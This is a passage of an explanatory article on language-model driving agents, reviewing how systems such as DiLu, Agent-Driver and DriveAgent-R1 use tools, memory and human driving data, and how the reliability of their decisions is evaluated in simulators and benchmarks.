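# Language-model driving agents: how they use memory, tools and human driving patterns, and how reliable their decisions are

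## What is a language-model driving agent, and what would "human-like" and "reliable" mean?

A language-model driving agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly observes a traffic situation, reasons about it and chooses what the car does next. The model may be a general-purpose one, such as GPT-3.5 or Gemini, or one trained further on driving data. The first prototypes date from 2023. Most of these agents have driven only in simulation, though a few have since driven real cars. Their designers often say that the agents drive, or at least reason, like a person. Whether that is true depends a lot on what "like a person" means.

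### From the conventional chain to the agent loop

Conventional self-driving software is a chain of four stages that engineers build and tune separately. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of lanes and objects. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), notes that perception errors grow as they pass down the chain and that hand-written rules handle rare situations (the "long tail") badly.

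*Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023), one of the first attempts to use a language model for driving, starts from the long tail of rare situations. Its example is a pickup truck that crosses an intersection with traffic cones in its bed. A human driver recognizes the cones as cargo, but software that has learned to treat cones as roadworks may brake hard. A special rule for cones on trucks will fail if the cones have fallen onto the road. Fu and colleagues argued that driving needs three abilities that conventional systems lack: reasoning from common sense and experience, interpretation (explaining a decision), and memorization of past cases.

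Fu and colleagues then connected GPT-3.5 to a simulated motorway. Because the model accepts only text, they gave it perception tools, which are functions it could call to check which actions were available and whether each was safe. It worked in a cycle of thought, action and observation known as ReAct, and passed over 60% of its drives without training for the task. Other demonstrations were single cases. Given descriptions of two photographs, GPT-3.5 advised driving on behind a truck loaded with traffic cones in one, and slowing down in the other, where cones also lay on the ground. When two cars met in a narrow lane, it advised stopping, which was safe but overcautious. After a human expert's correction was added to its memory, it advised driving on in a similar alley. These hand-picked cases show that the model can give such answers, but they are little evidence of how often it does.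 Fu and colleagues called the work preliminary.

Later agents kept this arrangement. In *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trace a line from *Drive Like a Human* to DiLu, which reviews its own mistakes instead of waiting for an expert, and Agent-Driver, which adds a tool library. In the loop they describe, the agent retrieves past driving experiences that resemble the present scene, combines them with current information, reasons, and decides. It may then reflect on the decision and write the lesson back into memory. The loop repeats as the car moves and the scene changes.

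Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4AD*, compare the language model to a brain, with perception as the eyes and the control software as the hands. The comparison mainly helps to show what the model does not do. In their system, a component called the situation descriptor turns the output of perception into sentences, and an executor turns the model's answer into motion. If the descriptor leaves out a cyclist, the model cannot recover that information by reasoning.

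### Three designs

The simplest design prompts a general-purpose model without further training, using text or, if the model is a vision-language model (VLM), camera images. The designer writes the instructions, perhaps adds a few solved examples, and asks for a decision. The model usually answers with a meta-action, a coarse choice such as "slow down" or "change to the left lane", though some agents write short programs instead. A newer model is easy to swap in, but the design is slow. Cui and colleagues note that language models typically need seconds to process text.

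A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a VLM trained on driving data to output a path or control commands directly. Hu and colleagues write its general form as

action = H(F(x))

where x is the input (images, lidar points, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", the car's own speed), F is the vision-language model and H is an added part, the action head, which turns the model's internal state into motion. Some heads write the action as text. Others compute numbers directly, pick the best of several candidate paths, or start from random noise and refine it into a path. The result may be a series of points for the car to pass through, a speed and curvature over time, or steering, throttle and brake values. Having language and motion in one model does not make them agree. *DriveMA* (2026), a recent VLA system, starts from the problem that a model can state the correct decision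 in words and then predict a path that does not carry it out.

An end-to-end policy without language also uses a single neural network to go from sensor data to a planned path, and learns to do so from human demonstrations or by trial and error. The idea goes back to ALVINN, an early system that long predates language models. Such a policy has no natural way to take spoken instructions or give reasons, and Hu and colleagues count its opacity among its main faults. It is still a useful baseline for judging the other two designs. If it drives as well as a VLA model with similar training, the language provides an explanation but may not improve the driving.

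These categories overlap in practice. In what Hu and colleagues call dual-system designs, a slow VLM passes advice to a fast conventional planner, which keeps the car on a physically possible path. Researchers also still build prompted agents that choose among coarse actions. In *Reason--Imagine--Act* (2026), a language model picks a template such as a lane change, a world model (a learned predictor of how the scene will develop) simulates several ways of performing it, and the system executes the safest.

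### One decision, worked through

Take an invented case: a road with three lanes and a slow car ahead. The format below follows the prompts of DiLu, which Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DiLu*, fed with each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The descriptor might produce this:

> You are in the middle of three lanes, driving at 25 m/s. In your lane, a car 60 m ahead is driving at 20 m/s. In the left lane, the nearest car ahead is 90 m away at 28 m/s and the nearest car behind is 50 m back at 25 m/s. In the right lane, a truck 20 m ahead is driving at 19 m/s. No vehicle is accelerating. The available actions are 0 (change to the left lane), 1 (keep lane and speed), 2 (change to the right lane), 3 (accelerate) and 4 (decelerate).

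Fixed instructions before this text tell the model what its task is and require it to reason in steps and finish with a single action number. Sound reasoning would compare the options. The car is closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s, so keeping its speed leaves 12 seconds before contact. Accelerating to 30 m/s would halve that to 6. Moving right would put the truck just over 3 seconds away. In the left lane, the car ahead is pulling away and the one behind is not gaining, so there is room. Slowing down is also safe but loses time. The model therefore chooses the left lane and answers "0".

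A decoder reads the number and hands the corresponding meta-action to the simulator, in this case Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator which many of these agents use. According to its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a meta-action only changes the target lane or target speed; conventional controllers do the driving. Farama Foundation's *Control* gives the details. For the lane change, the controller measures how far the car is from the centre of the new lane, converts that distance into a sideways speed, the sideways speed into a heading, and the heading into an angle of the front wheels. Had the model chosen to decelerate, the target speed would have dropped from 25 to 20 m/s, with an acceleration of

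acceleration = K × (target speed − current speed)

where K is a fixed constant. Braking is therefore strongest at first and fades as the car approaches its target.

So the language model doesn't control the brake directly and can only choose from the menu of actions. Highway-env's default target speeds are 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so an agent already at 20 m/s (72 km/h) cannot choose to slow down, even when it has good reason to. If it picks an unavailable action, the simulator treats that as "keep lane and speed", which is not always safe.

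Response time also matters, because real traffic doesn't pause for the model's answer as the simulator does. Wen and colleagues reported a decision delay (the time between the observation and the moment the command takes effect) of 5 to 10 seconds for DiLu. In the example above, the car would cover 25 to 50 of its 60 metres during that delay.

### Simulators, tests and metrics

An open-loop test compares the path a system plans at each moment of a recorded drive with what the human driver did. The plan never affects the scene. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions move the car and change what it sees next, so small errors add up. A plan that drifts 20 cm towards the kerb barely affects an open-loop score, because the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human had it. In a closed-loop test, the car is still 20 cm off when the agent makes its next decision. Many of the systems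 in Cui and colleagues' overview that output paths report results on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, while DiLu and similar text-based agents drive in Highway-env, so the two groups' scores are not comparable.

Studies in this field often use three simulators. Highway-env shows traffic from above as moving rectangles and can give the agent exact positions and speeds, which removes perception errors. Its standard task, described in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, lasts 40 seconds on a four-lane road with 50 vehicles and rewards driving fast without collisions. CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator with streets, pedestrians and traffic lights, and it can give agents simulated camera and lidar data. nuPlan starts from recordings of human driving on real streets and lets the tested car depart from them. The other road users either replay their recorded movements or react according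 to a formula. If they replay their movements, a car behind may hit an agent that brakes earlier than the human did.

That formula is usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard description of how a driver follows the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²]

D = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. D is the gap the driver wants, which is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra margin when closing in. The comfortable rates of acceleration and braking are a and b. As *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* explains, the parameters describe a driving style. A careful driver has a large T, while a pushy driver has a small T and high values for most of the other parameters. With the defaults in Farama Foundation's *Behavior*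 (T of 1.5 seconds, s₀ of 10 metres, a of 3 m/s² and b of 5 m/s²) and a desired speed of 30 m/s, an IDM driver in the worked example would want a gap of about 64 metres but have only 60, and so would brake gently at about 1.8 m/s².

The other cars in highway-env follow the IDM and a lane-change rule that weighs a driver's own gain against the braking it forces on others. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a traffic simulation in which language models are the drivers, uses the IDM as a safeguard by limiting each speed change a model outputs to a collision-free value. If a simulation like this has no crashes, that is partly because of the IDM.

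Among the metrics, success rate is the share of test drives completed under the test's own rule, and the rule needs reading. For DiLu it was 30 seconds at a reasonable speed without a collision. CARLA's leaderboard uses a driving score from 0 to 100. In the current version, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor

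P = 1 / (1 + sum of infraction weights)

with weights of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian on the way gets 50. So does one that drives half the route without fault and then gets stuck. Earlier versions multiplied a separate factor for each infraction, so a driving score means little without the version number.

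Time to collision (TTC) measures how close a drive came to going wrong. For a car following another,

TTC = gap / (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

as long as the car behind is faster. Otherwise TTC is infinite, as *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) spells out. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark with scenarios written by language models, takes the lowest TTC in each drive and sets its thresholds at 1.0 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event.

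The TTC formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed and direction, so it misjudges turns, as Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues (2025) show in *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration*. It also misses danger on straight roads. A car 5 metres behind another, both at 30 m/s, has an infinite TTC, though any driver would call that tailgating. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) notes that a large fraction of car-following gets no risk reading because the gap isn't closing. A good TTC record is therefore weak evidence of safe following unless the following distances are reported too.

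### Three meanings of "human-like"

Papers on driving agents use "human-like" in at least three senses, often without specifying which. In one sense, an agent is human-like if its designers modelled its decision process on human thinking, with memory, common-sense reasoning and reflection, whether or not it drives like a person. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) defines the term similarly, as having the perceptual and cognitive abilities of human drivers, including social awareness and a grasp of unspoken norms.

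In another, statistical sense, an agent is human-like if its gaps, speeds, braking and lane changes have the same distribution as those of human drivers in the same situations. Researchers can test this by comparing the agent with recorded data or by asking people to judge. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), a car cut in ahead of participants. When a human drove it, 75% judged the driver to be human, compared with 62.5% for a model based on game theory and 12.5% for a rule-based one. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, distinguish human-likeness "in a positive sense", meaning typical competent driving, from a fuller kind that includes late reactions and excessive braking. A passenger would want only the first kind, but someone testing a self-driving car in simulated traffic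 needs the lapses too, because a lead car that never reacts late is safer to follow than a real one.

The remaining sense is safety at a human level. This could be measured against the collision rate of ordinary drivers or against a model of an attentive driver, as in the benchmark that Markkula and Dogar cite from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. Short simulated drives are far from enough to show that an agent meets either standard. An agent that completes 99% of its 30-second drives at 25 m/s has a collision about every 75 kilometres, while human drivers commonly go many thousands of kilometres without one.

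A system can have any one of these without the others. An emergency brake can be safer than a person without any human-like thought. A perfect statistical copy of human drivers would crash as often as they do. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) reports a merging experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro left almost exactly the average human gap (3.84 metres, against 3.85 for people) yet collided in 25.45% of trials. In the same experiment, OpenAI's o3 never collided but kept far larger gaps than people do.

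### What "reliable" would require

A driving agent is reliable if its decisions are right across repeated trials, changed conditions and different models. More than one decision can be right. In the worked example, changing to the left lane and slowing down are both acceptable, so alternating between them from run to run doesn't make an agent unreliable, but sometimes moving in behind the truck does.

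Repetition matters because language models usually pick at random from a range of likely answers, so the same prompt can produce different actions. A few drives give only a rough estimate of how often an agent succeeds. Seven successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Changed conditions include denser traffic, an extra lane, bad weather or a reworded prompt. Results should also hold across models because developers replace them often, and a result from one model is weak evidence about language models in general until somebody repeats it with another.

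Early results already give reason for caution. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in the Highway-env simulator with tools that checked each action, and it passed more than 60% of its drives without any examples to learn from. A few months later, Wen and colleagues tested the same model in the same simulator without such tools, and it completed no drives until they gave it examples from memory.

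## What do callable tools add to a driving agent?

GPT-3.5's early results with and without tools suggest that tools matter, but they come from two separate experiments. Both used Highway-env, which supplies every vehicle's exact position. On a real road, a function that reports the car ahead can only report what the perception software has detected.

Agent-Driver is a harder test of the idea because it uses recordings of real streets. Its first version appeared in November 2023, and later tool-calling models reuse much of its design.

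### From sensor data to text

In *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2024) let GPT-3.5 call four neural network modules. The detection module finds objects and their sizes. The prediction module estimates where each object will go over the next three seconds. The occupancy module divides the surroundings into a grid and estimates which cells will be occupied at each moment. The map module finds lanes, road edges and crossings.

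Most of this output is irrelevant to any one decision, and all of it is numerical. Mao and colleagues therefore wrote a library of more than 20 functions, each of which returns one part of it as text. For example, `get_leading_object_detection` returns the position and size of the vehicle ahead in the same lane, and `get_future_trajectories_for_specific_objects` returns the predicted paths of the objects the model names. Another function returns the distance to the edges of the road. A few return everything a module has found, but their descriptions include an instruction to avoid them if possible.

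In one published example, the agent's car is creeping forward at 0.92 m/s, braking gently, with an instruction to go straight on. The system prompts the model to decide, one type at a time, whether it needs detections, predictions, occupancy or map information. The model first calls the function for objects in front, which returns one car at (4.36, 9.56) and another at (−3.70, 13.08), measured in metres to the right of and ahead of the agent's car. It then requests predictions for both. The car on the right is predicted to stay where it is, and the one on the left to pull away and cross to (0.57, 21.35) within three seconds. The model declines occupancy information but requests map information, which puts the road edge 7.5 m away on the left and 4.0 m on the right.

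The model now has a few lines of relevant text instead of a full list of objects. However, it can make mistakes in choosing what to look up. Here it declined the occupancy information, which could have shown, before planning, anything on the road that the detector had missed.

### Two memories and a chain of reasoning

Agent-Driver then consults two memories. Its commonsense memory is a list of rules in plain language, such as keeping a safe distance from objects ahead and staying on drivable ground. Users can edit the list without retraining, for instance to suit another country's traffic law. However, the rules are only added to the prompt, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

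The experience memory holds past scenes, each with the path the car took. The search has two stages. First, the system turns the present scene into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares it with the stored ones:

S = Q Λ Kᵀ

Here Q is the present scene, K the stored scenes, Λ a set of weights for the parts of the description, and S the similarity scores. The system keeps the nearest few scenes and shows them as text to the language model, which picks the one that seems most similar.

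In the example, the search returned three scenes, in all of which the car was moving at about 1 m/s and braking gently. The traffic matched less well, since the scene the model picked had a car almost straight ahead at 9.5 m and a stationary truck behind it, and neither was present in the current scene. The stored path covered 2.86 m in three seconds and ended almost at a stop. So the memory mainly gave the model an example of how a car already braking at this speed had continued to brake.

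The reasoning itself has four steps, and the result of each goes into the next:

1. The model lists the notable objects and their likely effects.
2. It picks a driving plan, which is either "stop" or one of five manoeuvres combined with one of six speed changes, 31 plans in all.
3. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which Mao and colleagues had fine-tuned on human driving, writes the path as six points half a second apart.
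4. A collision check tests the path and, if necessary, changes it.

In the example, the model listed both cars as notable and chose to move forward while slowing down. The decision was sensible, but its reasoning wrongly placed each car within the safety zone after half a second. The nearer car was stationary, more than 4 m to the side and 9 m ahead, and the model's own car would travel less than half a metre in that time.

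Another published scene, with a crowd of pedestrians, shows the last two steps. The model singled out a person 18.8 m ahead who was about to cross from right to left, and again planned to slow down. The gap between points on its path shrinks from 2.47 m at the start to 1.93 m at the end, which means braking from about 4.9 to 3.9 m/s. The check found no collision, so the agent kept the planned path.

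### What the collision check can catch

Mao and colleagues call the last step "self-reflection", but the language model takes no part in it. A program places the car at each of the six points and looks for obstacles within a safety margin on the occupancy module's map. If it finds one, it computes a new path τ by minimizing

‖τ − τ̂‖ + Σ λ/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where τ̂ is the model's path, d is the distance from a point on the new path to a nearby obstacle point, and λ and σ are constants. The first term keeps the new path close to the original one, and the sum pushes it away from obstacles.

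This check works well for one kind of error, a path that runs into something the system has registered. Language models are prone to this error when they write coordinates as text. The check can catch it even when the detection module missed the object, provided the occupancy module registered it.

But the check compares the path with an estimated map rather than the road itself. Both modules work from the same sensor data, so both may miss a pedestrian hidden by glare, and the check will then approve a path straight through that person. A false obstacle makes the program bend a safe path unnecessarily. The check may also miss a small object between two points on the path if the margin is too small, because at 15 m/s the points are 7.5 m apart, which is longer than most cars.

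Wrong perception can also mislead the model before the check begins. Mao and colleagues reported two failures caused by wrong estimates of which way a large vehicle, such as a bus, was facing. The agent took an overcautious turn in one and accelerated when it should have slowed down in the other. They nevertheless suggested that perception was no longer the bottleneck, because the collision rate stayed between 0.21% and 0.24% when they swapped in other detection, prediction, occupancy and map modules. But they swapped one competent set of modules for another and did not test the agent with wrong detections, and the two failures suggest that perception is still a bottleneck.

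### Agent-Driver's results

The main test of Agent-Driver was open-loop, on 6,019 recorded scenes from nuScenes. Agent-Driver's planned path was on average 0.74 m from the human driver's and overlapped another vehicle in 0.21% of cases. For UniAD, an end-to-end policy without language from which Agent-Driver took its modules, the figures were 1.03 m and 0.31%. These collision rates are averages over three moments. At the last of them, three seconds ahead, about 29 of Agent-Driver's plans collided, compared with about 43 of UniAD's. This version of the metric ignores pedestrians. On another version that includes them, Agent-Driver's collision rate was 0.09%, compared with 0.14% for the best competitor, VAD.

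These were strong results for 2023, but open-loop scores can reward a plan that just continues the car's present motion. Mao and colleagues tested for this by giving their planner only the car's own state, with no information about other traffic. It still scored 0.93 m and 0.32%, about level with UniAD.

They also removed the parts of the system one at a time, in versions trained on a tenth of the data. Only the last row includes the collision check.

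| Version | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All other parts present | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| No tool library | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| No traffic rules | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| No experience memory | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| No reasoning about notable objects | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| No driving plan | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| All parts, with collision check | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Every removal made collisions slightly more common, but a difference of 0.05 percentage points is about three scenes out of 6,019, which could easily be chance. The version without tools still received the whole output of the four modules, which roughly doubled the length of its input. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of selecting information rather than access to it. The clearest benefit of selection is a shorter prompt.

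The collision check, which is ordinary geometry, made the largest difference in the table. Fine-tuning on human driving mattered even more. When Mao and colleagues instead gave the path-writing model a few examples in its prompt, the error rose from 0.74 to 1.90 m and the collision rate from 0.21% to 0.79%. Most of Agent-Driver's open-loop performance thus seems to come from imitating human paths and checking them for collisions, with tools and memory contributing only a little.

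The later version of the paper, published at COLM 2024, adds a closed-loop test on ten routes in the CARLA simulator, with perception modules from another system. Agent-Driver completed 91.37% of the distance, more than any competitor, but its driving score was 57.33. VAD, which has no language model, completed 87.26% and scored 64.29. Agent-Driver must have collected more penalties, since it scored lower despite driving further, though Mao and colleagues call the scores "on-par".

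The time per decision could not be measured because GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers. Each decision needs several model calls in sequence, so it was probably not fast.

The system described above dates from 2023 and used GPT-3.5, which could not process images, so it depended on tools for all its information about the road. Later models take camera images as input, which changes the role of tools.

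### Models that learn when to call a tool

In 2025, researchers began to train vision-language models to call tools in the middle of their reasoning. In *AgentThink*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and a tool library modelled on Agent-Driver's, with extra functions for cropping images, estimating depth and finding any object the model names. GPT-4o wrote about 18,000 worked examples. Each step in an example contains a smaller question and a label showing whether the model can answer it unaided or needs a tool.

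AgentThink, like most of the later models, is trained in two stages. The model first learns to imitate the worked examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In AgentThink, the score depends on the final answer, the reasoning steps and whether the model used tools properly.

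On DriveLMM-o1, a set of questions about driving scenes, the fully trained model answered 71.35% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 37.81% for the untrained model. Imitation alone raised accuracy to 62.95%, and reinforcement learning without the tool reward raised it to 64.58%, so rewarding good tool use added almost seven percentage points. None of these comparisons tests the fully trained model with its tools switched off.

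DriveMLLM, a second benchmark of questions about distances and positions, separates the effect of tools from that of training somewhat better. The untrained Qwen model averaged 44.72%, and 57.18% when its prompt forced it to use tools. The trained AgentThink averaged 56.96%. Tools helped with measuring, but learning when to call them did not raise this average further.

A large tool library may also be unnecessary. In *OmniDrive-R1*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) objected that external perception models cannot learn together with the language model that calls them. They gave the same Qwen model a single tool, which zooms in on part of the picture. During training, the model earned a reward when the enlarged region matched the label it had given that region, and the reward shrank with each further call to discourage endless zooming. The model answered 73.62% of the DriveLMM-o1 questions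 correctly, slightly more than AgentThink with its whole library.

*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (Chen, Jia and Zhong, 2026) reports the highest score so far among these Qwen-based models. Chen and colleagues argue that AgentThink received tool results computed in advance instead of calling the tools live. Their own model makes live calls to a library of 27 tools, of which the experiments used 20. It made about two calls per question, and 99.74% of them ran without error. Their system also fixes a weakness of the earlier libraries by treating an empty result from the object detector as inconclusive, instead of as proof that nothing is there.

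Chen and colleagues' model reached 79.09% on DriveLMM-o1. With all its tools but no memory, it reached 72.16%, hardly better than AgentThink. The model still has difficulty with precise positions. On a benchmark that involves identifying objects' current positions and predicting them over the next three seconds, it succeeded in only 3.9% of cases on average. The researchers leave closed-loop driving to future work.

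### Better answers or better decisions?

All these scores measure how well questions are answered. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the wider field, argues that validating a driving model requires evidence that it chooses better paths and recovers better from trouble, not just that it answers accurately. Far fewer studies have measured how tools affect driving decisions.

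The most useful study of callable tools is *DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its model receives the front camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and chooses four meta-actions covering the next eight seconds, such as "decelerate, straight". It can decide directly or first use tools to fetch a view from another camera or from up to five seconds ago, zoom in, estimate depth, or search for objects in three dimensions. In training, tool use earned a bonus only if the result beat the model's own tool-free answers by more than a fixed penalty per call.

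Zheng and colleagues tested this model and several general-purpose models, with and without tools, on nuScenes and on their own recordings of unusual situations. The table gives the accuracy of the first action in per cent. An action is correct if it matches the human driver's, and a more cautious speed earns partial credit.

| Model | Unusual situations: without → with tools | nuScenes: without → with tools |
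|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.06 → 23.64 | 30.18 → 28.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.58 → 24.01 | 33.11 → 32.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83 → 43.38 | 45.46 → 46.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.99 → 43.18 | 46.84 → 48.25 |
| GPT-5 | 56.30 → 56.48 | 48.75 → 49.11 |
| DriveAgent-R1 | 45.27 → 51.34 | 52.58 → 52.96 |

Tools made the small untrained models worse. GPT-5, the strongest general-purpose model in the test, gained almost nothing. DriveAgent-R1 gained six points in unusual situations, too large a gain to attribute to chance with 1,500 test scenes, but its 0.38-point gain on nuScenes could well be chance. Tools therefore seem to help decisions when the scene is difficult and the model has learned to use them. The general-purpose models in the table have since had several successors, which may use tools better or need them less.

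A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same training but no tools. Over all four actions, such a model matched the human driver 42.70% of the time with the front camera alone and 43.10% with all the cameras. DriveAgent-R1 matched the driver 45.42% of the time, a modest improvement. When Zheng and colleagues removed all of DriveAgent-R1's images, it still scored 38.24%, so speed and navigation instructions account for most of its accuracy.

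Even three licensed drivers who did the same task matched the recorded sequence of actions only 49.29% of the time. Since there is often more than one acceptable action, a gain of a few points shows only that the agent chose what one particular driver chose slightly more often, not that it became safer.

Tools can help or harm the model's decisions. On a dark road, the object search found a pedestrian the model had overlooked, and the model slowed down. At a junction, the model correctly identified its light as green, but then fetched a side view, mistook a red pedestrian signal for its own light and decided to stop. In another scene, where Zheng and colleagues forced the model to use a tool, it examined an unimportant sign and kept its speed while a car cut in ahead. They concluded that the model relies too readily on new evidence from its tools.

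Slow decisions are another obstacle. DriveAgent-R1 averaged 6.74 seconds per decision, and 7.91 when it always used tools. Its plan covers eight seconds in four two-second steps, so three of them would be over before the plan was ready.

*MTRDrive* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring driving. Its model retrieves similar past scenes, including the tools that proved useful in them, and then calls tools of its own. In unfamiliar roadworks, it chose the right combination of speed and direction in 33.5% of cases, compared with 17.3% without the retrieved experience. This comparison measures the effect of the experience, not of the tools. The model's paths also scored 88.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other vehicles do not react to the tested car. WoTE, a specialized planner, got the same score. But the model did not write out its reasoning in this test, and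 that is the stage at which it would normally call tools, so the score is weak evidence about their value.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that tools improve answers about distances and positions, and some evidence that they improve a trained model's choice of action in unusual recorded scenes. No closed-loop test has compared any of these tool-calling models from 2025 and 2026 with and without its tools.

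In some newer test environments, tools let an agent control the car as well as get information. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city, the agent has to find out which tools its vehicle offers, including ones that set the target speed, brake and change lanes. It can call several tools in one turn. Between turns, traffic keeps moving and the car follows its last commands, so the agent also has to judge when to look again. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla through three tools, which also provide both information and control. *AutoAgent0* (2026) combines tools with safety measures for closed-loop driving.

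## Does remembering past situations make the agent safer?

Designers give a driving agent an experience memory so that it can reuse decisions that worked and avoid repeating its mistakes. Agent-Driver gained little from its memory in an open-loop test, but memory has produced much larger gains in closed-loop tests. The reliability of those larger gains depends on what the memory contained and how many drives the researchers ran.

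### Solved examples in the prompt

DiLu, the text-based agent from 2023, stores each experience as a description of a scene paired with the reasoning that led to a good decision in it. Wen and colleagues wrote the first five pairs by hand. At each decision, DiLu uses embeddings, as Agent-Driver does, to find the stored scenes most similar to the current one. It adds them to the prompt as solved examples, which GPT-3.5 can draw on when reasoning about the current scene. The decisions in these examples can differ, and one published prompt contained two decisions to keep speed and one to slow down.

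Wen and colleagues counted how many of the 30 one-second steps the agent survived in each drive. Without memory, the median was below 5. With 40 experiences in memory, the median was 25 with one example per prompt and 27 with three. With five examples, the agent completed almost all of its ten drives.

The DiLu paper also compares DiLu with GRAD, a driving policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and does not use language. On four lanes, DiLu completed 70% of its drives and GRAD 69%. On five lanes with denser traffic, which neither had practised on, DiLu fell to 35% and GRAD to about 10%. DiLu had 40 experiences in its memory, while GRAD had trained for 600,000 episodes according to the main text. According to the appendix, it was 600,000 single actions, which is far less training. Each setting had ten test scenarios, and 35% of ten is not a whole number, so some scenarios must have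 counted more than once. Even with 20 drives, a result of 35% is consistent with a true rate from 18 to 57%.

Wen and colleagues also extracted 20 experiences of real traffic from CitySim, a set of drone recordings, and these improved driving in the simulator. The CitySim experiences held up better in dense traffic than 20 experiences from the simulator itself, so the text seems to contain something more general than how one simulator behaves.

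### Learning from a crash

DiLu adds to its memory after each drive. If the drive succeeded, the system stores a few key decisions from it. If the drive ended in a crash, a reflection step gives GPT-4 the scene and the faulty reasoning. GPT-4 then looks for the error and writes a corrected version of the reasoning for the memory.

In one published case, the agent moved into the right lane and hit a car there. It had labelled the distance "appropriate", although the other car was only 0.34 m further along the road and 1.52 m/s slower. GPT-4 detected that the agent had never calculated the distance. GPT-4 then computed a time to collision of 0.34 / 1.52 = 0.22 seconds and selected slowing down as the correct action.

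The new decision is sensible, but the reasoning is only partly right. Cars are several metres long, so these two were side by side, and the right lane was unsafe because the other car was already in the space the agent would have moved into. If that car had been slightly faster than the agent's, the time to collision would have been infinite, and the same reasoning could have led to the same crash.

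Wen and colleagues tested what the corrections add. With 20 experiences in memory, the median was 10 steps. Adding six corrections raised it to 21.5, while adding 12 experiences from successful drives raised it to 24.5, as did adding both. Learning from mistakes clearly helped, but there is no sign that it helped more than storing additional good decisions.

Studies of other language-model agents suggest that flawed lessons are common. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that learning from an agent's own failures did not work consistently across environments. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) measured errors in the lessons that the model Qwen3.5-27B stored in memory from simulated household tasks. The model gave false credit for success at a rate of 41.3%, and at a rate of 32.6% its lessons dropped a condition or sounded more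 certain than the evidence allowed. Stronger models generally made fewer such errors.

A flawed lesson can also lead to more flawed lessons. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) shows this with Agent-Driver, which retrieved a wrong record, planned a worse path because of it, and stored that path as a new experience. The agent performed better when the researchers stored the correct path each time instead. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a less direct process, in which a general lesson shapes the agent's behaviour and the agent then draws its next lesson from that behaviour.

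Human correction avoids some of this. *LimSim++* (Fu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a route through one of CARLA's towns, using a platform built on CARLA and a traffic simulator. Without memory, the model reached its destination in 50% of drives. With ten stored experiences, three of them in each prompt, it reached its destination in every drive. Its driving score rose from 64.7 to 89.2 on the platform's own scale, which also rewards comfort and speed. Decisions took 3.2 seconds with memory and 2.4 seconds without it.

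At one junction without traffic lights, the agent without memory stopped well short of the line and waited until the 80-second time limit ran out. When its prompt included a similar past case, the agent determined that it did not have to stop and drove on.

This is a large effect, but the test was favourable. Fu and colleagues took the agent's wrong decisions from an earlier experiment, corrected them with expert knowledge and stored them in its memory. The results without memory come from that same experiment, on a single route, so the agent with memory apparently drove a route on which its mistakes had already been corrected. GPT-4 without memory succeeded in 90% of drives on this route, so switching to a better model helped nearly as much as adding memory.

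### Matching the danger instead of the words

It is hard to retrieve relevant dangerous situations from memory by matching text descriptions, because scenes with the same danger may differ in every vehicle number, position and speed, and similar descriptions may differ in the one gap that matters. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) replaces the text description with a grid.

The grid has five rows, from behind the car to well ahead of it, and three columns for the car's own lane and its neighbours. Each cell holds a number from 0 (safe) to 3 (critical). Most of the numbers come from the driver risk field, a model of how much danger a driver perceives around the car. In the car's own lane, the numbers depend on distance and time to collision (TTC). A road edge counts as 1. The scene becomes a string of 15 digits, and the system can check whether exactly the same string has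 occurred before.

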